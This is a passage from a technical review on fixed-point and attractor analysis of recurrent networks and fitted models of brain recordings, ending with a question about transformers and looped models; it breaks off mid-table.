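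Networks can arrive at the same dynamics because of how they are trained, even when the task allows other solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show this with a linear network that must reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay τ but can output anything at other times. For a long enough delay, the network with the smallest weights that solves the task approaches a line attractor. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution.

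If the network instead has to use as little activity as possible, a good solution is a long chain of units. The signal starts small and grows as it passes along the chain, reaching the output at the right moment. With τ = 10 and a pulse of size 1, a single decaying unit needs a total squared activity of at least 27, while a chain of 100 units can work with about 0.3. The chain's only fixed point is at zero, so a search for fixed points would not reveal the memory. But the chain amplifies noise along with the signal, and Qian and Pehlevan find that robustness to noise and low activity generally conflict in such networks. A brain that has to limit its activity might therefore use a different solution from the one standard training finds.

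*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for alternative solutions. The method trains networks one after another and penalizes each new one if a linear model can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. On all the tasks tested, the resulting networks worked without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, and tended to store information in directions of state space that changed over time. Some performed better than ordinary networks on difficult inputs unlike those in training. Thousands of networks trained from random starts may therefore all develop a line attractor even though the task does not require one.

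## When does fixed-point analysis mislead?

A fixed-point analysis can be wrong even if every calculation is correct. The search may miss an important point, or a slow point may look like an attractor. The linear approximation may fail in the states the network visits during its task, or the inputs may change too quickly for the fixed points to explain the network's activity.

### Points that the search misses

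Minimizing q from states that the network has visited can miss a fixed point that matters only after an unusual input. The omission is rarely obvious from the list of points found. If the search finds two neighbouring attractors but no saddle between them, it may have missed one, because the boundary between two basins usually contains a saddle.

Katz and Reggia's directional fibers offer another way to search for fixed points. One chooses a direction c and follows the states whose velocity is a positive, negative or zero multiple of c. These states usually form curves. Every fixed point lies on one of them, because its velocity is zero times c.

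Directional fibers, the sets of states whose velocity is a multiple of a chosen vector c, can lead to fixed points that minimization misses, but following them doesn't guarantee a complete list. Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example has velocities (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₁/2 − x₂, with a saddle at the origin and attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½). For c = (1, 1), the two velocities must be equal, which gives the curve x₂ = x₁/(4 − 2x₁²). Following it from one attractor leads through the saddle to the other. For c = (1, −1), the states form three separate curves with one fixed point on each, so a search that follows a single curve finds only one of the three.

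A complete list of fixed points is possible if the nonlinearity consists of straight pieces. Suppose we replace tanh(x) in the one-unit memory with a function that equals x between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it. With w = 2, the velocity is −x − 2 below −1, x in the middle and −x + 2 above 1. Setting each to zero gives −2, 0 and 2. Each solution lies in the range where its formula applies, so these are all the fixed points. With w = 0.5, the outer formulas give −0.5 and 0.5, which lie outside their ranges, so 0 is the only fixed point.

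Checking every region of state space for fixed points is impractical in a large ReLU network. Each unit is either on or off, so 100 units can divide state space into 2^100 regions, or about 10³⁰. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) proves that low-rank networks need far fewer checks. If the connection matrix has rank R, all fixed points without input lie in an R-dimensional subspace. Each unit's switch between off and on cuts this subspace along a flat boundary, so 100 units with rank 2 create at most 5,051 regions. In each region, one solves R linear equations and checks whether the solution lies inside.

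For a fixed rank R and a fixed number of pieces per unit, the number of systems to solve grows no faster than N^R, which is polynomial in the number of units N instead of exponential. The number still rises steeply with rank, and a rank-5 network of 100 units can have as many as 79 million regions. The proof does not cover tanh units or noise. Pals and colleagues used the method to list all the fixed points of a network fitted to simulated data from an approximate ring attractor.

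Fixed points can also guide how to simplify a piecewise-linear model. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) train networks in which some units are ReLU and the rest are linear. They make the ReLU units linear one at a time, which merges neighbouring regions, and stop before merging two regions with different fixed points. They then retrain the smaller network, starting from the weights of the larger one.

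A region normally holds at most one isolated fixed point, so a model with Q fixed points needs at least Q regions. For one chaotic system with five fixed points, the minimum is five regions and three ReLU units, since two units can produce only four on–off patterns. Tamura and Tanaka report that, on several chaotic systems and on two- and three-bit flip-flop tasks, their procedure often finds minimal models, while training a small network directly rarely does.

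The procedure protects fixed points only in regions that the trajectories visit. Retraining may also change the dynamics. The small model is therefore better evidence of what is enough for the task than of how the larger network did it.

### Slow points that look like attractors

Whether an analysis finds a line attractor can depend on the cutoff for q. If both weights of the two-unit accumulator are 0.99, its only fixed point is the origin, and a stored value decays at a rate of 0.01. At a distance d from the origin along the diagonal, q is 0.00005·d². A cutoff of 10⁻⁴ includes all states on the diagonal within 1.4 of the origin, so the plot shows a line. A cutoff of 10⁻⁸ includes only those within 0.014, so the plot shows little more than a point.

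The same problem arises in trained networks. When Smith and colleagues changed the tolerance for their jointly trained flip-flop network, additional marginally stable points appeared between the original eight. Marraffa and colleagues criticize such thresholds as subjective.

A stricter cutoff won't reveal a perfect line attractor, because trained networks are very unlikely to have one. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, explain why with two units that inhibit each other:

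dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w·x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w·x₁)

With w = 1, every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. With w = 0.99, only one fixed point remains, a stable one near the middle. With w = 1.01, the point near the middle is a saddle, and there are attractors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys the line of fixed points. Since connections in the brain change constantly, this seems to rule out continuous attractors as a biological mechanism.

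Ságodi and colleagues reply that the memory degrades little on the time scale of a task. With w = 0.99, the state drifts along the segment at no more than about 0.007 per time unit, so after ten time units a stored value has moved by at most 0.07, or 5 per cent of the segment's length.

They support this reply with a theorem by Fenichel, which applies to a bounded continuous attractor that attracts strongly from all sides. If the dynamics change by a small enough amount, a curve or surface of the same shape, called a slow manifold, remains nearby. It still attracts, and the state moves along it slowly. The average memory error after a time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. That speed also measures how close the network is to a continuous attractor, because a change in the dynamics no larger than this speed would restore one.

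To see whether training produces slow manifolds, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of 64 to 256 units to remember an angle or to track one from its angular velocity. The trained networks typically had a slow ring, but the number of fixed points on it varied, and a few networks used limit cycles instead. The memory error stayed within the predicted bound over the trained duration of 256 steps.

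Over much longer times, the fixed points determine the error. If a ring has eight evenly spaced attractors, a stored angle ends up at most 22.5 degrees from its original value. The maximum error rises to 45 degrees with four attractors, and a network with a limit cycle eventually loses the angle. Two networks can therefore perform equally well in training but have very different errors after a longer delay.

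The team also used a speed threshold to identify the slow manifold, so these results do not remove the need for a cutoff. They trained the networks with noise, which favours attracting manifolds. The theory also does not exclude memories that are far from any continuous attractor, such as Qian and Pehlevan's chain of units. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching trained thousands of networks on a working-memory task and found four distinct mechanisms.

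### One stable point behind the line

Marraffa and colleagues avoid the speed threshold by starting from a true fixed point. Its slowest eigenvectors span a line or a plane, which trajectories of the nonlinear system generally leave as they move away from the point. But if the eigenvalues meet certain conditions, there is a unique smoothest curve or surface, called a spectral submanifold, that is tangent to this line or plane at the fixed point and that trajectories do not leave.

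A small example shows how such a curve can look like a line attractor:

dx₁/dt = −0.01x₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁²

The origin is the only fixed point, and the slowest direction there is along the x₁ axis. The corresponding submanifold is the curve x₂ ≈ 1.02x₁². Trajectories get close to this curve within a few time units, then take hundreds more to approach the origin. With a loose cutoff, a search for slow points would find a line of them along the curve.

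Marraffa and colleagues found that the line attractor in the 100-unit network for Mante's context task is a curve along which states can move. With the sensory inputs off, states near the starting point move along it towards a single stable fixed point, slowing as they go. With steady sensory input, an unstable fixed point divides the curve into two basins, one for each choice, and the relevant input determines where the division lies.

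The equation dη/dt = η − η³ + u behaves similarly. With u = 0.1, the unstable point is at about −0.1, so a state that starts at zero moves to the positive attractor. If u is −0.1 instead, the unstable point is at about 0.1 and the same state moves to the negative attractor. Polynomials in a single variable reproduced the trained network's test trajectories with normalized errors of about 0.03 when there was sensory input and 0.05 when there was none.

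In Mante's account, evidence adds up along the line, whereas in this one, steady evidence determines which basin contains the starting state. Both accounts should predict the same effect of a brief pulse if the trial is short compared with the decay along the curve, and the selection vector did predict such effects well. Their predictions differ for long delays, because the displacement caused by a pulse would last on a true line attractor, but a small displacement would fade on the slow curve.

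Marraffa and colleagues found that the apparent ring attractor in the multitask network of Driscoll and colleagues consists of two curves that run from an unstable fixed point to a stable one, forming a loop. Over a long enough memory period, nearly all remembered angles would drift to the same value. Extending the memory period would test this directly.

The approach still depends on finding a fixed point first, so it can't help with points that the search missed. It does describe more exactly what happens after a trial would normally have ended. For a claim about memory within a trial, "approximate line attractor" may be accurate enough.

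### Where the linear approximation fails

The Hartman–Grobman theorem covers only hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue on the border between growth and decay. Near such a point, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the nonlinear trajectories into those of the linearization. So if the fixed point is an attractor or a saddle in the linearization, it is the same type in the network.

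The theorem does not specify how large the neighbourhood is. The relabelling can also distort distances, so two systems can match in this sense even if one moves much further or faster than the other. The theorem does not apply at slow points that are not fixed points.

The linearization at a non-hyperbolic fixed point may not show whether the point is stable. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ have the same linearization at zero, dx/dt = 0. Starting from x = 0.1, the state falls to 0.05 in 150 time units under the first equation, but grows without limit within 50 time units under the second. However, Smith and colleagues note that such points have not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

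Even at a hyperbolic fixed point, a linearization is valid only in a limited neighbourhood. The linearization of the one-unit memory at zero has only one fixed point, so it can't describe a region that also contains the fixed point at 1.915. Marraffa and colleagues note more generally that a region where a linearization is valid can't contain several isolated fixed points, a periodic orbit or a transition between them. No single linearization can therefore describe a network's whole switch from one memory to another.

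The linear version that Smith and colleagues trained together with an RNN avoids this limit by changing the linearization as the state moves. They call it a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. From the current state a(t−1), the additional network computes an expansion point e, and the next state follows from the RNN's Jacobians at that point:

a(t) − e = J_rec·(a(t−1) − e) + J_inp·(u(t) − u*)

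Here u is the input and u* is the constant input used for the linearization. The training also penalizes any movement of the RNN at e. This penalty had the largest weight in the experiments, to keep e close to a fixed or slow point.

Unlike in the flip-flop task, joint training did not noticeably change the RNN's solution to the context task. The linear version integrated the relevant input along a single pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, and the selection vector was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant input. An ordinary RNN had essentially the same solution, although its linearized dynamics were less accurate.

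Smith and colleagues also built the method into LFADS and fitted it to recordings of 202 neurons during 2,296 reaches by one of Churchland's monkeys. The model could have used a different linearization at each moment, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial. A single linear system therefore described the fitted model's dynamics, and four of its frequencies closely matched those found by jPCA.

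An accurate switching model shows that linear pieces are enough for the task. If joint training can't produce one, the computation may not reduce to motion around fixed points.

### Inputs that keep changing

When the input changes, the fixed points move, and the state may not follow them closely. In the equation dx/dt = −x + u(t), the fixed point at time t is x = u(t). If u(t) is sin(0.1t), the state follows the moving fixed point closely, with a lag of about 6 degrees. If u(t) is sin(10t), the state moves only a tenth as far as the fixed point and lags by 84 degrees, so the fixed point is a poor estimate of the state.

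One can detect this problem by repeating the search for several inputs that occur in the task and comparing how fast the fixed points move with how fast the state approaches them. It also helps to measure the state's distance from the nearest fixed point when the network gives its answer. If this distance is large, as it seems to be in the networks that recognise users' requests, the network may be computing with transients.

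Ceni and colleagues explained their networks' errors with graphs that suit tasks in which brief inputs move the state between attractors. They call the structure such a graph describes an excitable network attractor. The excitability threshold is the smallest push that takes the state from one attractor to another. Another kind of graph connects saddles through paths that the state can follow without a push, but Ceni and colleagues consider excitable connections more robust to disturbances.

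The threshold depends on whether the push is instantaneous or sustained. An instantaneous push must exceed 1.915 to switch the one-unit memory from its negative to its positive state, but an input of 1 suffices if it lasts long enough. Ceni and colleagues therefore account for the network's actual inputs when computing thresholds.

The two-bit flip-flop task has four memories and five possible inputs, counting the absence of a pulse, which gives 20 cases. The memory has to change in eight of these, so an ideal graph has four nodes and eight edges. Ceni and colleagues also designed small networks by hand that solve the task for any number of bits.

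The input in these tasks is zero most of the time, so the state can settle between pulses. The graph would be less useful for a network whose input changes constantly. Ceni and colleagues claim only that the graph helps with tasks that require a finite set of stable states, and they expect forecasting to depend more on long transients.

### Checks that an analysis should pass

Each of these problems can be tested by experiments on the trained network:

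1. Predict trajectories that played no part in the analysis, over many steps. One-step predictions are too easy, because a pattern with a time constant of 100 steps changes by only about 1 per cent per step, so even a forecast of no change looks accurate. The choice of error measure also matters. For a sine wave of 1.9 hertz, the reduced model of Marraffa and colleagues had a frequency of 1.92 hertz, compared with 1.91 in the full network, but a normalized trajectory error of about 0.5. It reproduced the rhythm much better than the state at each moment.

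2. Vary the tolerance by several powers of ten, and run the network from the accepted points for much longer than a trial. True fixed points remain at every cutoff that the numerical precision allows. If a line of points shrinks as the cutoff becomes stricter, the analysis should report how fast the state drifts along it.

3. Search an untrained network of the same design. Random connections can also produce slow patterns. In a large network of N tanh units whose weights are independent with variance g²/N, the eigenvalues at the origin fill a disc of radius g around −1. With g = 0.99, some patterns therefore decay at rates close to 0.01 without any training. A line of slow points aligned with the output weights is better evidence that the network has learned to accumulate.

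4. Perturb the state along the predicted direction. A push along the left eigenvector of a slow pattern should have a lasting effect, and an equal push orthogonal to it should fade. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's comparison of modifier directions with random ones was a similar test. The size of the effect is a stricter test than its presence, because the linearization predicts that as well. The pushes should be as large as those that the task's inputs produce, since a prediction that holds only for tiny pushes may not explain how the network responds to its inputs.

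## Can attractors be found in recorded brain activity?

The checks described so far require knowing the network's equations and being able to start it from any state. For a brain, researchers usually have only recordings from a small share of a circuit's neurons. They therefore fit a model to the recordings and search the model for fixed points. Any attractor they find is a property of the model, and they need further evidence to attribute it to the brain.

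### From spikes to a fitted model

A data-trained network is a network optimized to reproduce recorded neural activity. Many such models have the form

dz/dt = f(z, u)

n = exp(Cz + b)

where z is a hidden, or latent, state with fewer dimensions than there are neurons, u is the input and n is the list of firing rates. The model treats the recorded spikes as random counts with these rates.

Suppose z is the state of the one-unit memory, which rests at 1.915 or −1.915, and a neuron fires at 10·exp(0.5z) spikes per second. The neuron fires at about 26 spikes per second when z is 1.915 and about 4 when z is −1.915. In a 10-millisecond window the expected counts are 0.26 and 0.04, so most windows contain no spike in either state. A model therefore has to combine spikes from many neurons and many time windows to infer z.

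LFADS, which Pandarinath and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits a dynamical model to recorded spikes using two recurrent networks. One reads the spikes from a whole trial and computes a starting state for the other, the generator. The generator then runs forward, and its state determines the firing rates. Training adjusts both networks to make the recorded spikes as likely as possible, and a further component can infer unmeasured inputs. The trained generator has known equations, so a researcher can minimize q and compute Jacobians as in any other RNN.

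Inferring the inputs creates an ambiguity that more data of the same kind can't remove. The one-unit memory follows dx/dt = −x + 2·tanh(x). A unit without feedback, dx/dt = −x + u(t), produces the same activity if u(t) equals 2·tanh(x(t)) throughout. A model that infers its inputs could therefore fit this activity with either equation, even though without input the memory unit has three fixed points and the other unit has one.

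### Testing fitted models on known networks

Researchers test how often fitted models get the dynamics right by simulating recordings from networks they can inspect. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) provide such tests in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, which expands their earlier *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They train a network on a task, turn its activity into simulated spikes, fit a second model to the spikes, and compare that model with the original network.

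The collection has five tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, the set of 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues studied, control of a simulated arm, a memory stored in the timing of an oscillation, and a comparison of two cues by a nearly chaotic network. Most of the datasets contain fewer than 100 simulated neurons, which is typical of electrode array recordings.

Versteeg and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can fail. An underfitted model doesn't reproduce some of the true network's activity. A model can also have features, such as an extra fixed point, that the true network lacks. In dynamical misattribution, inputs drive activity in the model that the true network generates itself, or the other way round.

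A model can predict firing rates well even if its latent activity has features that the real system lacks. For example, if a model has two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, but its firing rates depend only on z₁, then z₂ can vary in any way without making the predictions worse. One way to detect this is State R², the share of variance in the model's latent activity that a linear function of the true latent activity explains. This requires the true latent activity, which is unknown for a brain. A substitute, cycle-consistency, measures how well the model's own firing rates predict its latent activity. It would detect z₂ in this example, but it can miss an invented feature that slightly changes the rates.

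On the flip-flop data, LFADS and a GRU inferred trajectories that closely resembled the true ones. A linear model's trajectories did not, because such a model can't have a separate attractor for each of the eight memories. The results were similar for a task in which the network has to remember a direction, where the linear model began to respond during the memory period instead of after it.

All three models seemed to do well on the arm task, but even a model with poor internal dynamics could have produced the right trajectories. The models received the true inputs, including signals about the muscles and the hand, and these inputs already contained much of the structure in the activity.

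The oscillation task produced a more worrying result. The true network stored its memory in the timing of its activity relative to an outside rhythm, but in the activity that LFADS inferred, different memories had different firing rates. As the team enlarged the model, its R² for firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State R², the share of variance in its latent activity that the true state explains, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing one with less accurate latent activity.

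Correct trajectories do not establish correct dynamics either. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a Princeton thesis, reports that models can fit simulated decision data without preserving the time scales of the true network. The same problem can arise even with a single neuron. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests models trained on the current and voltage of the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron and concludes that recovering the neuron's hidden states does not guarantee that a model has recovered the mechanism.

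### Fixed points recovered from data

JEDI, Jamkhandi and colleagues' model, recovered a known arrangement of fixed points. It uses an autonomous RNN (one without external input) whose connection weights can differ from trial to trial. A second network computes these weights from a short list of numbers that the model learns for each trial. The weight matrix has low rank, which reduces the number of networks that could fit the same data.

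Jamkhandi and colleagues fitted JEDI to the activity of a network that stores one of 36 directions. They used 2,880 samples, covering 20 variations of each direction and four periods per trial. The fit had an R² of 0.94, and the fixed points formed an approximate ring, as in the true network. This test was easier than fitting a brain recording because JEDI received the artificial units' activity directly instead of noisy spikes.

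In another test, the researchers drove a simulated network with sine waves between 1 and 10 hertz. As the frequency increased, the eigenvalues of JEDI's weights spread along the imaginary axis, which they took as evidence that JEDI recovers the spectral properties of the dynamics. However, JEDI has no input, so its recurrent weights had to generate a rhythm that the simulated network received from outside. The eigenvalues correctly describe the recorded activity but not the simulated circuit.

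The same problem affects JEDI's results from monkey motor cortex. The monkeys reached for one of eight targets while electrodes recorded from primary motor and premotor cortex. During movement, many eigenvalues lay close to the boundary between stability and instability. The fitted networks had stable fixed points that clustered by reach direction, and the neural trajectories ended at these points when the reach ended. Jamkhandi and colleagues infer that trajectories leading to stable attractors govern reaching.

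A steady input at the end of the reach could also hold the activity in place, and an autonomous model would have to represent this as an attractor. JEDI fits separate weights to each trial, so the eight clusters may not be eight attractors of a single system. The analysis gives a hypothesis about motor cortex that the recordings alone can't confirm.

A different approach makes the fixed points part of the model from the start. Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, fit a flexible flow field whose fixed points and Jacobians are parameters. They tested it on a damped oscillator:

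dz₁/dt = z₂

dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₁³ − 0.3z₂

This system has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues of about 0.86 and −1.16, and stable points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The model recovered all three fixed points from three observed variables, even when those variables were nonlinear functions of z₁ and z₂.

The method also does not assume that spikes are Poisson counts. Real neurons fire in bursts or pause after a spike, and a model that ignores this may treat the resulting variation as part of the dynamics. In simulations of 50 neurons whose spiking violated the Poisson assumption, the method predicted the latent dynamics better than a comparable model with an explicit noise assumption. But finding a fixed point in such a model is weak evidence that the circuit has one, because the model includes fixed points by design.

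### Unrecorded neurons can create false attractors

A fitted model can have an attractor that the circuit lacks, even when the model's inputs and single-neuron dynamics are correct. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, show this with two simulated networks that accumulate an input. One is a line attractor, and the other is a feedforward chain, like the one in Qian and Pehlevan's memory task, in which no pattern of activity sustains itself.

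The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. To see whether they contained a line attractor, the researchers used a score that Nair and colleagues had introduced:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. A score above 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts more than twice as long as the next, and Nair and colleagues took this as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The score wrongly suggests a line attractor in the chain, because the true network has no slow pattern.

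A chain of two neurons driven by independent noise shows how the error arises:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + noise

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁ + noise

Both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1, so both time constants are 1. If we record only x₂ and fit dx₂/dt = −x₂ + a·x₂ + noise, the best a is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂. With noise scaled to give x₁ a variance of ½, the covariance is ¼ and the variance of x₂ is ¾, so a = ⅓. The fitted time constant is 1/(1 − ⅓) = 1.5. It is too long because input from the unrecorded x₁ makes x₂ more persistent, and the fitted model represents that extra persistence as self-excitation.

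The error grows with the number of unrecorded neurons. If we record only the last neuron of a chain, the fitted time constant is about 11 for 100 neurons and 36 for 1,000, although every true time constant is 1. Qian and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of recorded neurons, the fitted model approaches a line attractor as the chain gets longer. A small model can't contain a long chain, so it can only reproduce a long memory with a slow eigenvalue.

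The fitted model is less likely to miss a real line attractor than to show a false one. If the circuit's connections are symmetric, the model does not overestimate the longest time constant. A nearly perfect line attractor remains visible in the fit even when most neurons go unrecorded, though it may appear to leak faster than it does. Failing to find a line attractor is therefore more informative than finding one, at least in these linear networks.

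Fitted models can also have false attractors when the recorded network is low-rank, as JEDI assumes. Qian and colleagues built networks of rank 2 and rank 3 in which every eigenvalue of the connection matrix was zero. With 5 per cent of the neurons recorded, the model fitted to the rank-2 network had a line attractor, and the model fitted to the rank-3 network had a plane attractor. In nonlinear networks, four common fitting methods produced limit cycles that the networks did not have. Adding hidden units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

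Researchers often give a model the fewest latent dimensions that explain most of the variance, and this makes the error more likely. For the two accumulating networks, this rule would select at most two dimensions, far too few to represent the chain. Delay embeddings, which combine successive observations as DSA does, did not separate the two networks either.

### How much more would one have to record?

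Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, estimate how the accuracy of a fit depends on the number of recorded neurons. In a simplified model with two stable states, they consider how fast small displacements grow near the point between them. As long as the recording covers a small part of the network, the error in the estimated growth rate is proportional to

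τ_latent/√N_obs

where τ_latent is the time scale of the computation and N_obs the number of recorded neurons. Halving the error requires four times as many neurons. If the computation is ten times slower, the same error requires a hundred times as many. Dinc and colleagues conclude that thousands of neurons may be enough to read out what a population represents at one moment, but that predicting its activity over seconds may require millions. The formula comes from a one-dimensional model linearized around a single point, so it is a rough guide at best for a real circuit.

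Knowing which neurons connect to each other can help identify the true dynamics without recording more neurons. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests this in a simulated zebrafish brain. One population of neurons depended on input from another, but an unconstrained model explained its activity with recurrent dynamics that the simulation did not have. When pushed to an extreme state, this model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate. Another model received a list of the connections between the two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered their signs and relative strengths, and it closely followed the simulation's true path after a push. The two models would be hard to tell apart without the push.

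### Using the variation between trials

Galgali, Sahani and Mante introduced a method called residual dynamics in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (2023). It treats the natural variation between trials as small pushes to the neural activity. When an experimenter repeats the same condition many times, the activity on each trial differs slightly from the average, and these differences are the residuals. If every trial receives the same input, the input affects the average but cancels out of the residuals.

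Suppose a population's activity follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 5 and starts at 10. It stays at 10, because the input of 5 replaces what the population loses at each step. From the average alone, one could mistake this for a perfect memory, x(t+1) = x(t). But if one trial starts at 12, its residual (its difference from the average) shrinks from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5, whereas in a perfect memory it would stay at 2. One can therefore find the factor of 0.5 from the residuals without measuring the input.

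In general the method fits

r(t+1) = A(t)·r(t) + noise

where r is the residual and A(t) can change during the trial. Eigenvalues of A(t) with a magnitude below one mean that disturbances fade. Galgali and colleagues applied this to the prefrontal cortex of macaques that judged moving dots and reported their decision with an eye movement. The dynamics changed over time but were stable throughout. During the eye movements, the average activity rotated strongly, but the residual dynamics suggested that inputs from other areas drove this rotation. This addresses the same ambiguity as in the dispute over rotations in motor cortex.

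The consistent stability also argues against one account of decisions, in which activity starts near a saddle point that pushes it towards one choice or the other. If that were so, residuals along the saddle's unstable direction would grow. But the evidence covers only the directions the recording captures, and disturbances as small as those that occur naturally.

An input cancels out only if it is the same on every trial. If attention varies from trial to trial and changes the input for several seconds, the residuals also last for seconds and the circuit looks slower than it is. Unrecorded neurons cause a similar error even without a common input, as the two-neuron chain shows. Qian and colleagues add that most methods for separating input from internal dynamics need repeated trials, which are unavailable when an animal behaves freely.

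### Pushing the activity and watching it return

An experimenter who changes the activity directly knows when the disturbance came and can choose its size and direction. Different mechanisms for holding a memory then predict different results:

| Mechanism | Push along the remembered direction | Push in another direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two point attractors | Small push fades, large push can switch the memory | Fades |
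| Line attractor | Lasts | Fades |
| Feedforward chain | Depends on the stage | Depends on the stage |
| Steady outside input | Fades | Fades |

*Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex* (Inagaki, Fontolan and colleagues, 2019) reports a test for point attractors in mice. The researchers trained the mice to remember, during a delay, which way to lick, and recorded from the anterior lateral motor cortex, a premotor area. During the delay, activity moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. The researchers used light to disturb the activity briefly. It usually returned to the end point it had been approaching, but sometimes it moved to the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

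The one-unit memory likewise returns after a small push and switches if the push takes it across zero. On a line attractor, a push along the line would have permanently shifted the memory by an intermediate amount.

The switches are stronger evidence for discrete attractors than the returns are. If a steady input from elsewhere held the memory, activity would also return after a push, but it should not settle at the opposite end point unless the push also changed the source of the input. The premotor area exchanges signals with other parts of the brain, so the experiment supports discrete attractors in the circuit that includes this area, but does not show that the area could sustain them alone.

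The first evidence for a line attractor in the hypothalamus came from a fitted model. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) proposed that activity along a slow direction holds the intensity of a mouse's aggressive state. Their evidence included a score that a feedforward chain can also reach.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested the proposal in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). They found similar dynamics in mice whose heads were held still while they watched other mice fight. Keeping the heads still let the researchers image individual neurons and stimulate chosen ones with patterned light. When they stimulated neurons that contribute to the line, the effects of successive pulses added up and lasted. Activity quickly returned to the line after they pushed it off.

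These two results rule out several alternatives. The experimenters supplied the pulses, so a lasting sensory input can't explain why the effects of the pulses persisted. Slow decay in every neuron can't explain why the effect of one kind of push lasted while that of another faded. A single point attractor would have erased both effects. The researchers also stimulated single cells and found selective functional connections among the neurons that contribute to the line. Mice in which these connections were stronger had more stable line attractors, which supports an explanation based on recurrent connections. However, the researchers relied on a fitted model to choose which neurons to stimulate.

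A feedforward chain could produce some of the same observations, depending on where the pulse enters. In a chain of ten units with a time constant of 1, raising the first unit's activity by 1 leaves the summed activity at 97 per cent of its initial size after five time units, because each unit passes the signal on as its own activity fades. The same increase in the last unit shrinks to less than 1 per cent in that time. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experimenter could recreate the pattern of activity found late in the memory period, which should persist on a line attractor but fade quickly in a chain. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely the stimulation would need to be targeted.

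Fitted models can also make predictions about such experiments. Qian and colleagues describe work by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, who used light to disturb activity in the motor cortex of monkeys. Models with unconstrained connections did not readily predict the response, but low-rank models captured the fast return of activity to a low-dimensional subspace. This is evidence for low-dimensional dynamics in motor cortex, but activity can return to a subspace that contains no fixed point.

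### Fitting models to the interventions themselves

Some recent models include the stimulation in the fit. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such data determine the latent state up to an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch and shift the axes. This is enough for fixed-point analysis, because an affine change of coordinates does not change the number of fixed points or the eigenvalues of their Jacobians.

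The conditions include a one-to-one relation between latent states and average recorded activity, which may not hold in a real circuit where some neurons are unrecorded. The data must also contain periods without stimulation. Even where stimulation is possible, the method has been difficult to apply cleanly. In recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, the analysis has to leave out the stimulated channels because the pulses saturate them.

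So far, only fitted models support the stable end points of reaching in monkey motor cortex and the proposals that line attractors accumulate reward. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* also relies only on a fitted model, an RNN fitted to recordings from a decision task, but makes the opposite kind of claim, that brief growth of activity outside the directions that encode task variables drives decision trajectories. Only recordings support the competing models of the prefrontal context task. Experiments directly support the discrete end points in mouse premotor cortex and the line attractor in the hypothalamus. Both sets of experiments tested how activity recovers over seconds, but did not determine which connections inside and outside the recorded area produce the recovery.

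## Does fixed-point analysis apply to transformers and looped reasoning models?

Finding fixed points requires a rule that repeatedly updates the same state. The LSTMs and GRUs that classified reviews have such a rule because they use the same weights at every word. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, then a small feedforward network, called the MLP, processes each token separately and adds its result.

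Each layer has its own weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged will usually change at the next. Suppose the state is a single number, layer A turns h into 0.5h + 1, and layer B turns h into 0.5h + 3. Layer A leaves 2 unchanged, but layer B turns 2 into 4 and leaves only 6 unchanged.

A transformer reuses its weights when it generates text, since it runs all its layers again for each new token. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* notes that this process can be read as recurrent. However, the transformer also caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens, and attention draws on this cache. The state that determines the next token therefore grows with every step and never returns to an earlier value, even if the model keeps writing the same word.

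Looped models come closer to an RNN. They apply one block of layers several times before they answer, so the same rule acts on a state of constant size. Researchers have treated layers, tokens and loops as time:

| What counts as time | Rule at each step | State | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Changes | Constant size | None shared by all layers, in general |
| Generated tokens | Stays the same | Grows | None for the full state |
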